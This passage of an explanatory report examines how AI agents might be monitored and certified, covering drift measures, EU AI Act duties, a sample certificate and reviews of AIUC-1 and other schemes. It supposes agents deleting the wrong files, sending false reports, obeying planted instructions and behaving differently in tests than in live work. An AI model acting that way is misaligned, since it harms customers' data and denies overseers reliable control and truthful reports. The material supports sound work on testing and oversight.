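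This only works while the March model is still available. The vendor should store the results of a fixed set of test applications with each snapshot, so that it can compare new results with them after the supplier retires the model. Snapshots of the memory also contain applicants' personal data, so privacy law limits how long the vendor or retailer can keep them. The vendor can use invented applicants in the test set to avoid this problem, but the notes in the memory would still contain real applicants' data.

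Stricter thresholds reduce missed drift but increase false alarms. Suppose the agent misread 2% of CVs at the assessment, and the vendor wants to know if the rate doubles.

| CVs checked per month | Errors that trigger the alarm | Chance of an alarm in a month if the rate has doubled | Chance of a false alarm in a month if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 57% | 14% |
| 500 | 16 | About 85% | About 5% |

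Reviewing the larger sample takes nearly 17 hours a month at two minutes per CV. Rarer failures are even harder to track. Even checking all 1,300 applications in a month wouldn't reliably show whether misdirected rejections had risen from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000.

### An attempt to measure drift

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, combines 12 measures into a single score, the Agent Stability Index. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable:

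> index = 0.30 × responses + 0.25 × tool use + 0.25 × coordination + 0.20 × boundaries

Each term is the average of three measures. "Responses" covers whether the agent answers equivalent questions in the same way. "Tool use" covers which tools it calls, in what order and with what values. "Coordination" covers how well several agents work together, and "boundaries" covers the length of outputs, new types of error and how often people have to intervene. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The index then covers windows of 50 interactions, and the alarm goes off when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

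In Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, half of the cases of detectable drift appeared within 73 interactions. Drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. All the results come from simulation and depend on the assumptions Rath built into it, although Nannini and colleagues cite the study as empirical. The assessor can't use the results to predict whether the hiring agent will drift, or how quickly.

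A more practical flaw in the index is that averaging can hide a dangerous change. Suppose the server agent starts deleting files in the wrong folders. The measure for the values it passes to its tools might fall from 1 to 0 while the other 11 stay perfect. The index would still be 1 − 0.25/3, or about 0.92, far above the alarm level. A baseline of 20 interactions is also very short, since 20 tasks without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 15%. Coordination also can't be measured for an agent that works alone.

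The separate measures are more useful than the combined score. A count of the hiring agent's mailbox searches would have jumped in the fourth month, when the agent started looking up applicants. The vendor could set an alarm for each measure, with the strictest limits on the tools that can do the most harm.

### Monitoring, incident reports and yearly audits

| Source of the duty | What has to happen | When | Who checks from outside |
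|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 (high-risk) | The provider monitors the system's performance | Throughout its lifetime, under the provider's own plan | National authorities, if they ask |
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk) | The provider reports serious incidents | Within 15 days, or sooner in the gravest cases | National authorities |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The certifier carries out a surveillance audit | At least once a calendar year, with recertification after three years | The certifier |
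| NIST AI RMF, Manage 4.1 | The company carries out a monitoring plan that includes managing changes | The company decides | Nobody |

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically". Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, such as an applicant's own assistant. Much of this data is in the retailer's logs, so the vendor needs a contract that gives it access. The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The July amendments instead give the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template, which leaves vendors three months before the high-risk requirements start.

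The duties in Articles 72 and 73 may already apply to AI in regulated products. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists them as applicable since 2 August 2026. If that is right, the maker of an AI-controlled infusion pump has to monitor the pump's compliance two years before the requirements themselves apply, and should ask its national authority what to measure until then.

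Serious incidents under Article 73 include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. If the hiring agent ranks older applicants lower because of their age, the vendor probably has to report it, because EU law prohibits age discrimination in recruitment. Under the text adopted in 2024, the deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These periods start when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a vendor that monitors poorly may never face a deadline, though it would breach Article 72. Before informing the authorities, the vendor may not alter the agent in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This could rule out clearing the agent's memory or switching its model, so the vendor should take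 a snapshot at once and suspend the agent.

An outside certifier carries out surveillance audits even if nothing has gone wrong. It reviews changes, complaints, internal audits and earlier nonconformities, but doesn't have to examine the whole management system each year. If the software company changes the server agent's model the day after an audit, the next audit could be a year away, and the agent would complete 146,000 tasks in that year. The next audit would be the certifier's first chance to notice that the company never repeated its risk assessment.

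NIST's framework calls for monitoring in production but lets the company decide how often to review the results. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight doesn't give regulators adequate tools to supervise agents or intervene in their actions. The AI Act doesn't require even intermittent oversight of the server agent, because Articles 72 and 73 cover only high-risk systems. Unless a contract or another law requires more, the agent's company can replace the model, add a payment tool and let the memory grow for years without telling anyone outside the company.

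## Building a certification scheme for safe agent use

A customer who wants an outside opinion on the server agent itself, not only on how the software company manages AI, needs a certification scheme written for that purpose. A scheme is a set of rules that sets out what assessors examine, the requirements that apply and how assessors check them. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), an early working draft of an international guide, leaves these choices to the scheme's owner, such as a government or an industry association. The choices are hard for agents because a certificate that describes a real installation more closely proves more but goes out of date sooner.

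### What to certify

| Object | What a certificate could establish | What puts it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| The model | How often the model obeys planted instructions in standard tests | A new model version |
| The agent as sold | How the model, scaffolding and tools behave with the credentials used in testing | A new version of any part, or different credentials |
| The agent in one deployment | What the agent can do to one company's systems | Any of these, or a change in the company's systems |

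The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up that certifies agents, supports the last option for high-risk uses in finance. In July 2026, it sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. In it, AIUC argues that assessing the model alone can't establish whether a configured agent is properly controlled. It wants assessors to define an "operating envelope", meaning the tasks, tools, data, counterparties and limits within which the agent may work. The action inventory already contains much of this information.

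Assessing every deployment from scratch would take a lot of work. Suppose a maker sells the server agent to 200 companies, and an assessor needs 60 days to test its behaviour and three days to check one company's credentials. Full assessments for all 200 would take 12,600 days. Testing the agent once and then checking only the credentials at each company would take 660 days.

Aviation divides the work in a similar way. A type certificate covers an aircraft's design, and each aircraft also needs its own certificate of airworthiness. But an aircraft flies much the same for every airline, whereas an agent may handle one company's support tickets well and another's badly, so the check at each company should include some trials with that company's tickets.

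### Turning claims into requirements

The certificate drafted at the start of the assessment contained six claims. The first was that planted instructions do not change what the agent does. An assessor could no longer sign that claim, because a persistent attacker can manipulate even a resistant model.

Now that the company has cut the agent's permissions, it can support the narrower claim that a planted instruction can't cause a production change without an engineer's approval, or make the agent send data to anyone except the person who wrote in. The assessor still has to test the agent, because a planted instruction could make it send a customer false information or propose a harmful change that looks reasonable to the engineer.

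Each claim needs a requirement that the agent could fail. AIUC illustrates the steps with an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. For the server agent's backups, the objective is that the agent can't delete them, and the control is a credential that doesn't permit deletion. The assessor uses the agent's credential to send 20 requests to delete decoy files, and the agent's installation passes only if the cloud account rejects all 20.

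The ISO/IEC draft lists 25 properties that a scheme might cover, including "safety" and "trustworthiness". According to a drafting note, a property is unlikely to stay in the guide if nobody can describe it in a way that allows assessment. An agent scheme should also leave out properties that can't be assessed, and its certificates should not use the word "trustworthy".

The holder can choose the acceptable failure rate, provided the certificate states that rate and the confidence behind it. A few requirements, such as giving the agent no access to backups, should be the same for everyone. Otherwise, a company that waived one of them would have a certificate that looks the same as one from a company that met it.

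### Competence, access and independence

An assessor of the server agent has to read cloud permissions, design statistical tests and attack a language model. Few people can do all three well. The ISO/IEC draft refers scheme owners to existing standards for laboratories and certifiers, but it allows these bodies to declare their own compliance instead of being accredited. An agent scheme should require accreditation. It could also give each applicant laboratory an agent with ten hidden faults and reject those that find too few.

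The company has to give the assessor the agent's credentials, unedited logs and a realistic copy of the cloud account. The assessor should rely on records of tool calls, permissions and approvals, and treat a model's written reasoning as an unverified explanation, as AIUC advises banks to do. If the supplier won't identify the exact version of the model, the assessor can certify the access limits but not the agent's behaviour.

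Independence is harder to ensure because the company that wants the certificate normally chooses the assessor and pays the fee. An assessor that fails too many agents may lose customers to a more lenient one. The scheme's owner could reduce this pressure by assigning assessors at random, collecting the fee in advance and having a second laboratory retest one certified agent in ten. Rival schemes could still compete by being lenient, so a scheme should also publish how many agents fail and how many certified agents later cause incidents.

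### Expiry, updates and liability

A certificate's expiry date offers little protection if the company can change the agent between tests. If the company replaced the model the day after a test without telling the certifier, the agent could make 4,380 production changes before the next yearly test, or almost 1,100 before the next quarterly one. A program that compares the agent's settings and permissions with the certified list every night would reduce this to about 12. The program should report any difference to both the certifier and the company. Quarterly tests are still necessary, because the comparison can't detect drift or a model that the supplier alters without renaming it.

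If every security update suspended the certificate, the company would have a reason to postpone urgent repairs, so the certificate could make the agent less safe. The ISO/IEC draft has only a drafting note on the subject, which begins "Not sure how to tackle this." The scheme could let the company install a security update at once, while marking the certificate as conditional in a public register and requiring a short retest within five working days. A new model is usually less urgent, so the company can test it before installing it.

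The scheme must also settle who pays when a certified agent causes damage. The ISO/IEC draft repeats an established principle that a statement of conformity is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee. If the agent deletes a customer's files, the customer would normally claim against the software company.

A certifier that charged €50,000 and limited its liability to that fee would risk far less than its customer if it overlooked a credential that caused a €3 million loss. A limit of ten times the fee, backed by insurance, would give the certifier more reason to be careful, though it would charge more. The certifier should be liable only for negligent checks, since an agent that meets its stated failure rate will still fail occasionally.

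### A certificate for the server agent

Among the items that the ISO/IEC draft suggests for a certificate are excluded uses, the date of the next check and the accreditation of the bodies that did the work. A certificate for the server agent, with invented names and results, could look like this:

| Certificate SA-001 | Server agent in one deployment |
|---|---|
| Holder | The software company, which remains responsible for the agent |
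| Issuer | Example Certification, accredited to ISO/IEC 17065; tests by Example Laboratory, accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Requirements | Example Agent Scheme, version 1.0 |
| Valid | 15 January 2027 to 14 January 2028, while the public register lists it as active; next test due by 15 April 2027 |
| Scope | Maintenance of one cloud account and replies to tickets and mail, with the model version, prompts, tools, memory settings and credentials in the inventory of 8 January 2027 |
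| Excluded | Other cloud accounts, work for other agents, and maintenance during a security incident |
| Data recovery | The agent's credentials cannot change or delete backups. The company restored its data in 3 hours 10 minutes (limit: 4 hours) and keeps copies for 90 days. |
| Authority | The systems refused every test request that exceeded the requester's rights, lacked an engineer's approval for a production change, or went to an address outside the approved list. |
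| Harmful changes | None in 3,000 trials, and engineers rejected all 150 planted requests. Estimated limit: one harmful change in ten years, with about 90% confidence. |
| False reports | None in a random sample of 600 tasks. Upper limit: 0.5%, with 95% confidence. |
| Planted instructions | In 150 scenarios, an adaptive attacker with 200 tries in each caused no unapproved change and no disclosure to a third party. Upper limit: 2% of similar scenarios, with 95% confidence. The annex names the model that ran the attacks. |
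| Not established | Resistance to attacks that build up over several months, or that the agent behaves the same in tests and in live work |
| Conditions | An engineer approves each production change. A program compares the agent with the inventory every night. The assessor may inspect without notice. |
| Immediate suspension | A new model, tool, credential or connected system before a retest; removal of the approval step; a harmful change or data leak; a missed test; refusal of access |
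| Conditional status | A security update or a small change to the prompts, until a retest within five working days |

A customer could use this page to find weaknesses as well as strengths. At the upper limit for false reports, the agent could still make two a day across its 400 tasks. A customer who depends on those reports could ask for a larger sample or require a separate check of every report that a backup is complete.

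The certificate also leaves out the draft's claim about other agents and instead excludes work the agent does for them. If the company connects the helpdesk agent to the certified one, the certifier suspends the certificate until someone has tested the two agents together.

### AIUC-1

AIUC's scheme, AIUC-1, already includes third-party tests of the agent. Auditors accredited by AIUC assess the company's controls, while AIUC tests the agent repeatedly and issues the certificate. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also describes both attack tests and a structured audit. According to Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional AIUC-1 accreditation, the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, and the agent is tested with thousands of hostile prompts before it can be certified.

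The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 active requirements, several of which fit the server agent well. Requirement B006 calls for safeguards against actions beyond the agent's authority, and D004 calls for an outside test of its tool calls at least every three months. But the requirements don't set a number of trials or a maximum failure rate, so a buyer can't tell from them whether planted instructions may succeed once in 1,000 tries or once in ten.

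Some of the safeguards in the sample certificate are optional under AIUC-1. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control, and the requirement that users be able to pause or stop the agent (C009) is optional. Companies may also give each agent its own identity and protect its logs against tampering, but the July text lists neither as a core control.

AIUC-1 requires approval for certain changes, such as a change of 10% in test performance. That would be a poor threshold for the server agent. If its success rate on production changes fell from 99.9% to 91%, the drop would be below the threshold, but the agent would get about one change wrong every day.

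Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, and with which tools and data. A vendor could get a version certified that only answers questions and sell one that also changes customers' accounts. Zeltser advises buyers to check which model versions, tools and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

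Zeltser's larger concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on certification. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit security organisation, says AIUC's team also looks for gaps before the audit and helps the company close them. AIUC may therefore be judging its own advice. The process typically takes four to eight weeks, which is too short to include the five months of planted requests that the sample certificate is based on.

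AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money. The strength of that reason depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. If a partner insurer paid most of the claims and AIUC earned a commission on each policy, AIUC could still gain by certifying more agents. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* adds that AIUC's early investors include Ben Mann, a founder of Anthropic. Buyers of agents built on Anthropic's models should know about this connection, though it doesn't show that AIUC favours those agents.

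AIUC is fairly open about the limits of certificates. It disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board, and warned that relying on a few assessors or test methods can create "correlated false confidence". It also accepts that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a particular bank has configured an agent properly. Customers can cite this if a supplier treats an AIUC-1 certificate as sufficient on its own.

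### STAR for AI, Singapore's framework and ISO/IEC 42007

The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme examines security controls. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes two levels. At Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire about its controls, and the Alliance offers an AI-driven service that grades the answers. At Level 2, an outside assessor builds on an existing assessment, such as an ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

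Neither level, as described, includes a test of the agent. If the software company wrote in the questionnaire that its agent can't delete backups, the grading service would assess that answer without asking the agent to delete one. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in June that companies in its public registry can show that their agents have been tested by displaying an AIUC-1 mark, if they hold that certificate. A buyer should look for this mark before assuming that a listed company's agent has been tested by an outside party.

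Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Kroehl, whose company runs an identity system for agents, describes it as the first comprehensive governance framework for them. According to Kroehl, it requires each agent to have a verifiable digital identity and an audit trail showing whose authority it acted under. Kroehl mentions no outside test or certificate. The audit trail would help an assessor trace a deletion to ticket 5512, but it would not stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder.

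ISO/IEC 42007, the planned guide developed from the 2024 working draft, is for people who design schemes. A scheme's owner would have to turn its guidance into requirements before anyone could test an agent against them. ISO lists the text as a Draft International Standard, and DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) gives 3 November 2026 as the end of the German comment period. DAkkS, Germany's accreditation body, expects publication in late 2027.

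The experts behind the working draft disagreed about whether to combine a certificate for an AI system with one for the organisation's ISO/IEC 42001 management system. Supporters considered the combination the strongest basis for trust. Opponents objected that an organisation sets its own objectives and assesses its own risks, so its standards may be lower than others would accept.

For the server agent, it makes sense to combine a management system audit with tests of the agent itself, as long as a good audit can't make up for a failed test. The tests would show what the agent does now, and the management system should make the company reassess it when someone later asks for a new tool.

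### Audits of the companies that make models

Two new kinds of audit in the United States will not fill this gap. Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

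Both assess developers rather than agents in use. An auditor at OpenAI could check whether the company follows its own safety procedures, but would not normally see which credentials a customer has given an agent. The hiring agent's vendor builds on another company's model, so the vendor would normally fall outside both arrangements.

The server agent's assessor could still use the results. For example, if an auditor found that a supplier often changes its models without notice, the assessor could test more often.

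### Insurance, liability and safety arguments

An insurer has its own money at stake, so it may examine an agent more carefully than an assessor who is paid whatever happens. The insurer can charge more for an agent with administrator rights or refuse to cover it. But insurers set prices from past losses, and agents have only a short history of these.

Many insured companies may also suffer losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies whose agents run on the same model, and each has a 1% chance of a serious loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims that year. If an attacker finds an instruction that works on all the agents, the insurer could face 1,000 claims in a week. AIUC recommends that banks and authorities monitor such shared dependencies. An insurer would need much of the same evidence as a certifier, so insurers are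 more likely to use an assessment to set premiums than to make it unnecessary.

A software company that is liable for the damage its agent causes has a reason to find the cheapest effective safeguards, including ones that no standard mentions, even without a certification scheme or a pass mark. Nannini and colleagues include the EU's revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that providers of agents have to consider.

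But liability depends on victims discovering the harm and proving its cause. An applicant whom the hiring agent ranked too low may never learn of the mistake. A small company may also be unable to pay for a large loss, and money doesn't make a clinic's leaked patient records private again. Certification can help victims prove the cause, because it can require logs that connect each action to a request and an approval.

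A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain already have to write them. For the server agent, the main claim might be that it can't cause a permanent loss of customer data. One supporting claim is that the agent can't reach the backups, and the decoy test is evidence for this. Another is that the company can restore its data, which the restoration exercise supports.

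A reviewer then looks for ways the conclusion could be false even if all the evidence is correct. Suppose the company keeps backup copies for only 14 days, and the agent deletes a file that month-end billing needs. By the time the invoices fail three weeks later, every copy that contained the file is gone. The decoy test and the restoration exercise both succeeded, but the company has permanently lost the file. The sample certificate therefore requires the company to keep backup copies for 90 days.

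A safety argument is better than a checklist at finding dangers specific to one company. But customers can't easily compare two safety arguments, and a skilled writer can make a poor one persuasive. A certification scheme can combine the two methods by having the company write the argument, an independent reviewer challenge it, and the certificate list the tested claims in a standard form.

### Whether to certify agents now

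The most serious objection is that a certificate could make people less careful. Customers tend to see a badge on a website, not the row headed "Not established". An engineer who knows that the agent is certified may approve its requests more quickly, which would undermine one of the results on the certificate. A scheme can require every badge to link to the full page but can't ensure that people read it.

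The tests are also immature. Chu places the most severe threats among slow or hidden attacks on teams of agents, their suppliers and their governance, but only 6.3% of the classifications in the survey fall into that area. A test run at a single moment can't catch some of these attacks, because an attacker can plant something weeks before it takes effect. Assessors can't yet close this gap in testing, but they can list it on the certificate.

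Zeltser compares AIUC-1's incentives with those of credit-rating agencies, which issuers paid to rate their securities. This arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. US regulators had similarly delegated much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down, and 346 people died.

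Certification would cost small firms a larger share of their revenue. If an assessment with quarterly retests cost €100,000 a year, it would take 5% of revenue at a company with sales of €2 million, but only 0.05% at one with sales of €200 million. Large suppliers might welcome strict rules that keep out competitors. The scheme could offer a cheaper level for agents with read-only access, since the ISO/IEC draft allows for different depths of assessment. The draft also discourages overlapping schemes, under which a small firm would pay several times for much the same check.

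Few developers publish their tests, so buyers mostly have to choose between agents without comparable results. If 100 customers each test the same agent, they repeat most of the work, and many will lack the skill to do it well. One good test with a published method could serve them all, though each customer's credentials would still need a separate check.

Other fields began certifying products before their testing methods were mature. US fire insurers supported a laboratory for electrical equipment in the 1890s, when electric light was still new in most buildings. It later became UL, whose mark now appears on many household appliances. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because an AI agent, unlike a lamp, can change its behaviour after sale and can receive malicious instructions. But it shows that testers can start with a few dangers they know how to measure.

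Delaying a certification scheme would not keep certificates off the market, because suppliers can already advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a completed questionnaire. Many buyers will assume from these that someone tested the agent. A narrow certificate that states the agent's failure rates would be less misleading.

The case for certifying now is therefore good where access limits and human approval prevent most of the harm, and poor where safety depends mainly on how the model behaves. The server agent could get a certificate with its reduced rights, but not with its original administrator credential. For the hiring agent, an assessor could certify that rejections wait 24 hours and that every email discloses the use of AI. The assessor could not certify that the agent ranks applicants fairly until the scheme defines how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

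Before issuing certificates, the scheme's owner should check whether different laboratories get similar results. It could give five laboratories copies of the same agent and ask each to run 3,000 trials. If the agent's true failure rate is 1%, most laboratories should find between 19 and 41 failures. If one finds five and another finds 90, the results depend more on the laboratory than on the agent, and the scheme isn't ready to issue certificates.
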